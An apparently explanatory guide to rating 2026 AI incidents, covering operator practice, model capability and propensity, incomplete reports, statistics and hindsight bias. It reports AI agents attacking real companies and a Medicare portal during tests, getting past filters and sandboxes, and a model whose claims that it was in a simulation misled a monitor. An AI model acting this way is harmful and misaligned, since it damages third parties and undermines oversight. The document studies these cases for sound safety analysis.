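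AISI also changed the setup while keeping the same model. It stated explicitly in the instructions that only the local systems on a list were permitted targets. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

In ordinary office work, Astra did better than Sol. OpenAI tested both in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found Astra significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol drew 73, though Astra searched for login details more often. A model can therefore be more dangerous than its predecessor in a hacking test and safer in an office. The illustrative example assumed that the newer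 model multiplies the risk by the same amount in every setup, but real models evidently don't, so a propensity note should always name the setup.

Anthropic made the most thorough comparisons after its models broke into real companies during Irregular's tests. It cut off the incident transcripts just before a harmful step and had nine models continue from there. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 had decided to publish its malicious package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, the later Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in all of them.

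Newer models weren't always more restrained. In replays of a transcript from an internal research model, the older Opus 4.6 declined to continue about 85% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never declined. These replays are weak evidence of what each model would do from a fresh start, because each model chose only the next step after another model's actions.

Anthropic therefore also built simulated hacking tasks that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The software running these tests is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high. The ranking is more useful, although Anthropic is wary of drawing conclusions from small differences.

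One of Anthropic's simulations isolated propensity by simplifying the attack on Hugging Face so that any of the models would have had the skill to carry it out. None of the eight production models attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained this variant in settings that encourage reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut the designers didn't intend. The result suggests that training can change how willing a model is to attack, apart from how skilled it is.

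### The same model in different setups

After the July intrusion, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during a hacking evaluation. It compared the short, generic instructions it normally gives research models with the system prompts and harnesses (scaffolding) from its products. Using those from either ChatGPT or the programming agent Codex could reduce the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the rate with the generic instructions.

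OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "can drop" describes what is possible rather than typical. The comparison changes the prompt and the harness together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The remaining risk also depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold cut from 50% would still leave one run in 200 affected, and a laboratory that does thousands of runs would see such cases regularly.

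The finding reassures OpenAI's customers, but it also suggests that much of the behaviour was under the company's control. A test of maximum hacking ability has to run without filters that block hacking, but it may not have to omit clear instructions to stay within bounds. Such instructions might slightly lower the measured ability, which an operator could test.

Anthropic's experiments made smaller changes. For the incident in which a real company had the same name as the fictional target, Anthropic edited what Claude Opus 4.7 had just read and replayed the decision many times.

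| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof of that made no difference. It had assumed it was allowed in, which one sentence from the operator would have corrected, at least at that moment.

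However, an instruction can lose its effect as a run continues. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. An instruction given at the start of a thousand-step run may therefore have much less effect than a short test suggests.

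An operator can also use old transcripts to test a monitor that wasn't running at the time. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. An outsider who hears that an operator "had monitoring" should ask what the monitor was given to read.

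These experiments changed Anthropic's view. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It has concluded that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

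People are still responsible for the model's part, because they trained the model. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward stopping when a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second because its staff found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. Training isn't part of the setup as defined here, so this decision belongs in the propensity note, not in the practice rating, but it is relevant to judging whether the developer was careless.

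### The 122 runs at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* on its July 2026 evaluation, the one with the false identities, also compares several models. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether, with internet access that AISI had deliberately provided so that they could download tools. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

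| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Counting runs is better than counting actions here, because counting actions makes one persistent agent's behavior look widespread. According to Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), seven of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 run.

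The 95% confidence interval for ten in 122 (8.2%) is about 4.5% to 14.4%. For Mythos 5 alone, it is about 11% to 35%. These calculations assume the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. One bad run may therefore have made others more likely, so the intervals should be wider.

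In terms of the chain, the chance of an opening was 100%, because every agent had the internet. The 8.2% therefore estimates only the chance that a model found a harmful use for the connection and went through with it. Besides the disabled safeguards, AISI's setup differed from a deployed product in several ways:

- The task itself was to hack something, which is not what most customers ask for.
- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope.
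- The agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. OpenAI says the prompt did name the networks in scope and several systems out of scope.

AISI's 8.2% is an average over seven models, weighted by how many runs each happened to get, so it isn't the rate for any one model even within AISI's setup. It would probably have been higher with more Mythos 5 runs.

Some observers blamed the setup. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no classifiers. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research put more of the blame on the models. He argued that similar behaviour had appeared at several developers even though they have billions of dollars'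 worth of incentive to prevent it.

The figures for each model partly support both explanations. If the setup explained everything, Sol and the five other models should have crossed the line about as often as Mythos 5, and they didn't. Mythos 5 crossed it in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the two models were equally prone to crossing it. This comparison is only fair if the faulty prompts were spread evenly between them, and linked runs weaken it further. AISI adds that some agents crossed the line even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. On the other hand, Mythos 5 stayed within its limits in 34 of 43 runs, and no agent could have contacted a stranger over a closed connection.

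The practice rating is a moderate shortfall, with medium confidence. AISI had a reason for opening the connection, and its security staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. But it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it had no live monitor built for this one. AISI says it didn't revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

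### When nobody has published a rerun

Most incidents come without any controlled comparison, but an outsider can often find a rough one.

Sometimes several models have been tested in the same setup. Models from four developers got onto the internet during Irregular's tests, so a quirk of one model can't explain the incidents. The cause could be a bad setup or a fault that all advanced models share. To tell which, an outsider needs to know whether any models could have got online the same way but didn't. Reports seldom mention such models, so they are worth asking about.

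An incident report may also compare tasks. The hacking evaluation behind the July intrusion had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some unsolved tasks may be impossible, but unsolved tasks are also harder in general, so this doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the trouble. It does give strong reason to suspect the choice of tasks, which is part of the setup.

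Outsiders can run some experiments themselves. A version of Petri, the tool AISI used to simulate Astra's environment, is public, and Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript. A researcher could rebuild the reported setup in simulation and try a freely downloadable model. If that model does the same thing, the incident probably didn't require the newest capability. If it doesn't, the researcher learns little, because downloadable models trail the best ones by months. AISI warns that its measurement of that gap doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in hacking ability.

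Even when the incident can't be rerun, the chain shows which facts are missing. Suppose an operator discloses that an internet connection was open in all of 1,000 runs and that three of them caused an incident. The chance that the model notices the connection, multiplied by the chance that it then misuses it, is about 0.3%. That figure fits a model that always notices the connection but almost never misuses it, and also one that rarely notices it but always misuses it. To tell these apart, the operator would have to count the runs in which the model noticed the connection and carried on with its task. It can do this from the logs, if it has them, without running anything again.

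An operator's claim to have fixed the problem also needs a comparison, because without one an outsider knows only that the operator changed something. Eurasia Review argues that the organisation should reproduce the original failure where that is safe, then show that the new controls withstand a similar challenge.

If none of this is possible, the outsider shouldn't guess at percentages. It is often still clear that closing the opening would have prevented the harm, which is enough to rate the practice. The model's part can stay "unknown" until somebody tries another model in the same setup.

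## Judging from an incomplete report

An outsider usually has to rate an incident before all the facts are public, and some never will be. The outsider can often tell from the reason a fact is missing whether its absence makes the operator look more careful, or the model more capable, than it was.

### Why facts go missing

A victim's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the victim may not have noticed the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it and nobody noticed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic told the police about it in October.

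Sometimes the developer knows more than it publishes. Anthropic described the false tip in a report of 9 October on models that had acted on outside websites in ways it hadn't intended. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, notes that Anthropic named none of the outside organisations, at the request of some of them, but the police identified themselves in a press release. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, learned from a State Department official of another case, in which a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. When a developer leaves out a name, the organisation involved may have made its own statement.

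Legal and security limits keep other facts private. In July, Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts of its models' break-ins to protect the companies affected. Victims may also ask AI companies not to publish details. An OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. In one, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. Publishing a flaw too early can help attackers, but the website had already been offline for three days. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

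A report may also come out before the investigation is finished, in which case it may deserve little confidence even if it is honest. Anthropic explained in September that its analysis in July was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. It had found a fourth break-in by then but hadn't yet studied it in the same depth.

Finally, the records may not exist. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Under that policy, Services Australia's records of the break-in would have expired on 17 September, a week after OpenAI told the agency about it.

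The table gives the usual effect of each gap on a reader who takes the published account at face value.

| Why the fact is missing | Practice rating | Capability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed | Too kind, because the failure of monitoring is hidden too | Often too low, because the quietest successes are missing |
| The developer left it out | Usually too kind, because faults are embarrassing | Too high if it left out failed attempts or human help; too low if it left out whole incidents |
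| Legal or security limits | Usually too kind, because candid internal findings stay private | Uncertain, because outsiders can't judge the flaw or the target's defences |
| Investigation unfinished | Often too kind, because the obvious fault comes out first and others follow | Could move either way |
| Logs never kept | Too kind, unless the missing logs themselves count as a shortfall | Uncertain, because both failures and successes are lost |

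Most gaps in a report make the operator look better than it should. A company has good reason to mention a precaution that worked, so an obvious precaution it doesn't mention was probably missing. This is only a mild presumption, because companies also keep some defences secret. A missing fact about capability supports no such presumption, and should widen the range of that rating in both directions.

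### Not noticing and not telling

A delay in disclosure consists of the time the developer takes to notice an incident, which reflects its monitoring, and the time it then takes to tell the victim, which reflects its conduct once it knows.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Then, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age reports that the agent also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

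OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 23 September and said that "at this stage" nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

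Nearly 12 weeks passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI knew for at least 29 days of that time. Checking the facts before alarming a government takes time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning about the hole first and the details later.

The police in the Philadelphia case waited almost as long to be told about the false tip, but the delay had a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other things, but not submitting forms. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told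 the police nine days after that, on 7 October.

The police called the delay "unacceptable", which is a reasonable criticism of the 72 days. But once Anthropic knew, it told the victim in less than a third of the time OpenAI took. The two companies' practice ratings should reflect that difference, which doesn't show in the total delays (83 and 81 days).

Google publicly confirmed Gemini's May break-ins only in September, a delay that TechRadar puts at roughly four months. Google may have told the three companies earlier. Delays can be compared only if they are measured to the same event, such as the public announcement or the notice to the affected companies.

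A long delay in detection can also make a model look stealthy. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done in the four break-ins during its hacking tests, yet the earliest break-in went unnoticed from January to August because nobody had been looking in the right place. Such a delay should count toward the practice rating, and toward the capability rating only if the logs show that the agent concealed its actions.

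Developers can detect incidents much faster than this. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises other outlets' reporting, describes an escape from an OpenAI sandbox on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, although staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. It would be unfair to judge OpenAI's actions in June by a system it had in September, but a similar delay in detection would now be much harder to excuse.

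### What the author stands to gain

A company that blames a "misconfiguration" reassures its customers, but it also admits to an avoidable mistake, which helps anyone who sues it. The Pulse of NH reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

Attributing an incident to "unprecedented capability" excuses the operator and advertises the model, but it also gives governments a reason to regulate the company that built it. A company can gain or lose whether an incident is blamed on new capability or poor practice, so neither explanation should change a rating much without checkable details.

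Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows how much such an explanation can change. In July, Anthropic took "cautious optimism" from several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them flattering to Anthropic. One was that its most recent model had stopped attacking after identifying the target as real. By September, Anthropic had rerun the model from points in the same transcript, and the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck.

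This admission deserves more weight than the July list, but Anthropic still has an interest in making it. The company cites the difficulty of testing models as a reason to pace the development of advanced AI, a policy it supports.

Victims and governments also have interests that can affect how they describe an incident. Services Australia's internal briefing described the Medicare breach as "low impact", while Albanese called the situation unacceptable. Both can be right, because the briefing was about the damage and Albanese was talking about OpenAI's behaviour. But an agency whose website had a security flaw has reason to call the damage small, and a government planning AI safety legislation has reason to emphasise the company's failings.

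### Why the counts keep growing

The number of known incidents rose during 2026 partly because companies were searching their old logs. Anthropic widened its search in stages.

| Published | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 runs of hacking tests that might have had internet access | Three incidents, involving six runs |
| 9 September | A set of transcripts that the first search had missed, then about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | A fourth incident, making seven runs; nothing else as severe |
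| 9 October | A wider range of tests, including some with deliberate internet access, and less severe cases | The false tip, the visa applications and other unintended actions |

The fourth incident was the oldest of the four, so its discovery doesn't show that the models were getting worse. The October cases came to light because Anthropic had also begun looking for less serious incidents. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it looked first for incidents as serious as the summer's, found none, and then "broadened the search to lower-severity cases". A rising line on a chart of all these incidents would therefore mostly reflect how hard Anthropic had looked.

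The totals for OpenAI are even harder to interpret. On 25 September the company disclosed dozens of incidents in which agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images from ChatGPT users. Parekh cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many not yet public. Some of those came from exercises in which staff tried to make the models misbehave, so that total doesn't measure the same thing as the count of four break-ins.

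Outsiders discovered some cases. Data from the research firm Transluce showed that OpenAI agents made more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade data site between April and June and got around a filter. The Next Web reports that researchers also found at least ten undisclosed sites that OpenAI's agents had used. When outsiders keep finding cases a company hasn't disclosed, the company's own count is probably too low.

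A company that has disclosed nothing may be careful, or it may not have searched for incidents. The Next Web also observes that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. A company could therefore avoid the duty and the expense by not looking. To avoid rewarding that, the practice rating should give some credit for a thorough search, even one with embarrassing results.

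### Rates, denominators and zeros

To turn a count into a rate, an outsider needs a denominator, which is the number of times the event could have happened. Anthropic's July review gives one incident per 47,002 runs. One of the incidents involved four runs, so the review also gives one affected run in 23,501. Both figures are correct as long as the unit is clear. With only three incidents, the true incident rate could be from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000 runs (95% confidence interval), even if the search had found every incident.

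Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR's investigation. One of them recorded the January break-in.

The larger search could also have missed incidents. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so it would have missed any connection that left no such sign. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage, and a model's written reasoning could have misled Claude, as Mythos 5's had misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test.

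The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing the seven runs by the 9.2 million flagged transcripts gives about one in 1.3 million. Dividing them by all 481 million transcripts gives about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, though the models are no safer. About 98% of the 481 million showed no sign of internet access, so most probably offered no chance of a similar break-in. The best denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the internet connection was actually open.

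A count of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests and found no model that had broken through its sandbox boundary to reach unauthorised outside resources, although models had exploited several misconfigurations inside it. This finding is much more reassuring if there were 30,000 tests than if there were 300.

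If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is approximately

3 ÷ n.

Under the rule of three, the rate of an event could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 runs without one, and as high as 1 in 10,000 after 30,000 runs without one.

In AISI's 122 runs of a hacking challenge, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in their combined 44 runs. By the rule of three, their average rate of unsanctioned action could still be as high as about 7%, close to the 8% for all the runs. The results give little evidence about any single model. If each of the five had nine runs, an exact calculation allows any one of them a rate of up to 28%.

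The same arithmetic applies to a company's claim to have fixed a problem. If one run in 23,501 used to go wrong, the company needs about 70,500 clean runs before it can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all. It also needs a search that would have caught a failure. If the search catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6 ÷ n.

### How much should new evidence move a belief?

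Many facts that come out about an incident make one answer to a question more likely without settling it. Under Bayes' rule, a new fact multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely that fact is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The numbers below are illustrative. An outsider starts out 20% confident in the claim "an older model would have failed here", which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

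| Evidence | Times likelier if the claim is true | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Investigators publish a log of the agent completing a difficult step without help | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The company calls the capability "unprecedented" | 1.2 | 0.90 | 47% |
| A newspaper reveals that staff ignored an alert | 1 | 0.90 | 47% |

To convert odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. For example, 0.75 ÷ 1.75 is 43%.

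The company's use of the word "unprecedented" is weak evidence because it would probably have used the word anyway. If there is a 90% chance that it would say "unprecedented" when the claim is true and a 75% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

The ignored alert makes the practice rating worse but doesn't change the probability of the claim, because staff could ignore an alert whether or not an older model would have failed. But if an older model had set off the alert by doing the same thing, the alert would be strong evidence against the claim, so it's worth finding out what set off an alert before deciding which rating it affects.

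Readers can easily count the same evidence more than once. If ten newspapers repeat the word "unprecedented" and a reader multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each, the probability rises from 43% to 82%, although the ten reports are only one piece of evidence.

The starting belief is open to argument, so it helps to try several. With the same evidence, someone who starts at 10% ends at 29%, and someone who starts at 40% ends at 71%, so the answer should be given as a range from 29% to 71%. Rerunning the same setup with an older model would narrow the disagreement. If the older model failed repeatedly, and that result were ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the 47% would become 90%.

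### Acting before the facts are in

People sometimes have to act while the answer is still uncertain. There are two ways to be wrong: a false alarm, which means acting when there was no problem, and a miss, which means not acting when there was one. If p is the probability of a problem, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of waiting is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

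p > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of a miss).

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to put a new model in a stronger sandbox because of the chance that an older model would have failed. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the stronger sandbox is justified when that chance is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The lowest estimate in the previous example is 29%, so everyone there should agree to the stronger sandbox, even if they still disagree about whether an older model would have failed.

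The bar is higher for a more expensive response. If withdrawing a popular product costs as much as the harm it might prevent, the bar is 50%. The estimates of 29% and 71% are on opposite sides of that bar, so finding more evidence may be worth the delay.

Services Australia faced this kind of choice on 11 September. Its staff had an unconfirmed email warning that anyone could run commands on one of its public servers without a password. Suppose leaving a real flaw open would be nine times as bad as needlessly losing access to Medicare statistics for a few days. Then a 10% chance that the email was right would have justified taking the portal offline that day. The agency started some security work but didn't take the portal offline until four days later, after confirming the flaw.

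The formula assumes that acting prevents the harm entirely and that waiting brings no new information. If a reliable answer will arrive tomorrow and little can go wrong tonight, waiting may be better even when p is above the threshold.

Blaming someone takes stronger evidence than taking a precaution. It is reasonable to close a website over a 10% chance of a problem, but someone who publicly accuses companies of negligence whenever the chance they were negligent is 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten, and those false accusations harm other people.

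### Publishing a provisional verdict

A provisional verdict should give its date, the most likely rating, the range the evidence allows, and the facts that would change it. For the Medicare breach, a verdict in late November 2026 could look like this:

| | Practice | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating | Poor | Low |
| Range | Moderate shortfall to poor | Low to moderate |
| Confidence | High for the notification, medium for the setup | Low |
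| Main reasons | The agent lacked the usual safeguards; OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn the victim after it knew | The flaw required no account or password; models had done harder things in tests by April |
| What would soften or raise it | Proof that OpenAI had limited and monitored the agent's connections | A specialist's finding that the flaw was hard to discover |
| What would confirm it | An alert in June that nobody acted on | An older model finding the same flaw |

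It also helps to name who holds each missing fact. OpenAI has the agent's transcript and the number of similar runs, and Services Australia has the server's logs and the flawed code. If either publishes what it has, the verdict should be revised.

The range for the Philadelphia tip should be narrower. The practice rating is poor, with medium confidence, because blocking form submissions would have been an easy precaution for a model visiting random websites. The capability rating is low, with high confidence, because models could already fill in web forms. Knowing how many other forms the model submitted would mainly affect the note on propensity.

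When new facts change a verdict, the old verdict should stay visible beside the new one, with the reason for the change. Readers can then see whether the author revises verdicts both towards and away from blame, or only towards it.

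## How public mood affects the judgement

Anyone who rates an incident already knows how it ended and has usually heard other people's verdicts. Both can change the rating without adding evidence about the staff or the system. Psychologists have measured some of these effects.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. The other four groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them read something false.

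Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. The experiment had six versions and 24 such comparisons. In every comparison, those who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Telling people to ignore the result barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not known what happened, the gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who hadn't known, it was 8.7 points. This second task closely resembles judging an operator's practice, where an outsider has to work out what a competent operator would have expected before the result was known.

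Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the war story mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who were not told the result rated it 4.3. In the same way, a strange log entry from the week before an incident can look like an obvious warning afterwards. It helps to ask how many equally strange entries were not followed by an incident.

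Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success with 890 participants in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. But other researchers have found hindsight bias in groups including surgeons, nurses and voters, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias in judgements of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty through the winter to raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so under Learned Hand's formula the operator was worth paying for if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Witnesses said the river had reached dangerous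 levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge, and that ice or debris caught under the bridge could dam the river.

Some students acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24%) chose to hire the operator. The rest acted as jurors after the city had saved money by not hiring the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The jurors heard almost the same testimony and were told to consider only what the city could have known, but 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable. About half of the jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events could have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it found against the city, compared with 58% of the others.

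The students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and nobody told them which side had the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also say the planners may have been the ones who erred, because people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. Even then, an operator who took precautions that looked reasonable at the time would face a harsher standard afterwards than the one that applied when it chose them.

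An outsider can roughly correct for hindsight. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning the result multiplied the odds people gave it by about two on average, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5. In the invented example of the closed test network, leaving it out was careless if the yearly chance of an incident was above 2%. Suppose a rater who knows about the incident puts that chance at 5%. Dividing the odds by two lowers the chance to about 2.6%, which is still above the threshold, but dividing them by 3.5 lowers it to about 1.5%, which is below. The verdict of carelessness therefore deserves medium confidence at most. If the rater's estimate were 30%, the verdict would hold even after the larger correction.

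### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is a separate error. It makes people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the odds were.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chooses a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success added 0.70 to the rating.

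Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether the result should have counted. Seven said it shouldn't, though it had affected their ratings. The bias remained in a later experiment with 40 students, where the decisions were simple gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect that the person choosing had known something extra.

The original study had only twenty students, but a much larger replication found a stronger effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) tested the heart case on 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, as a newspaper reader would. Ratings differed between the endings by 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. The difference was still 0.64 among people who believed that results should not count.

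In AI incidents, this bias may do more damage by making judgements too lenient than by making them too harsh, because so many incidents end without serious harm. In AISI's evaluation in July, an agent using false identities pressed a stranger to accept malicious code, and the stranger refused. AISI's decisions about internet access and monitoring would have been the same if he had accepted, so his refusal shouldn't improve its practice rating.

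Results can be fair evidence about a decision, though. If outsiders don't know what precautions an operator took, a bad result is some reason to suspect that the precautions were poor, and Baron and Hershey accept this. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats the result as a possible source of information about how likely the harm was beforehand, and complains that courts have no consistent approach to the question. For example, an escape through a supposedly closed sandbox suggests that the sandbox was weak. Once investigators have published how the sandbox was built, the escape adds much less evidence, and counting it again would be outcome bias.

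The experiments tested judgements of practice. The effects on the capability rating in this table are inferences from them.

| | Practice rating | Capability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | Too harsh, because the danger looks obvious | Probably too low, because the system's act looks less surprising |
| Outcome bias after serious damage | Too harsh | Too high, if the reader takes damage as a sign of skill |
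| Outcome bias after a lucky escape | Too kind | Too low, for the same reason |

### How repetition makes a risk seem likelier

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which is called the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how this can reinforce itself. Someone voices a fear after a striking event. As more people repeat the fear, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so still more people repeat it.

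People keep the chain going for two reasons. Some know little about the subject and reasonably assume that other people know more. Others privately doubt the prevailing view but go along with it to win approval or avoid censure. A crowd that appears to agree may therefore include few people who have looked at the evidence, and some who privately disagree.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or feed such a process "availability entrepreneurs". They can be in government, the press, business or charities, and their motives may be selfish or public-spirited. For example, environmental groups point to Chernobyl when they argue for tighter rules, and companies publicise enormous damages awards when they want to limit lawsuits.

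Cascades can also stay within one group. This fits the summer of 2026 fairly well, when two opposite stories were spreading. People worried about advanced AI repeatedly heard that AI systems were getting out of control, while many security practitioners heard that somebody had failed to secure a system. A reader in either group would see the same conclusion everywhere and could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

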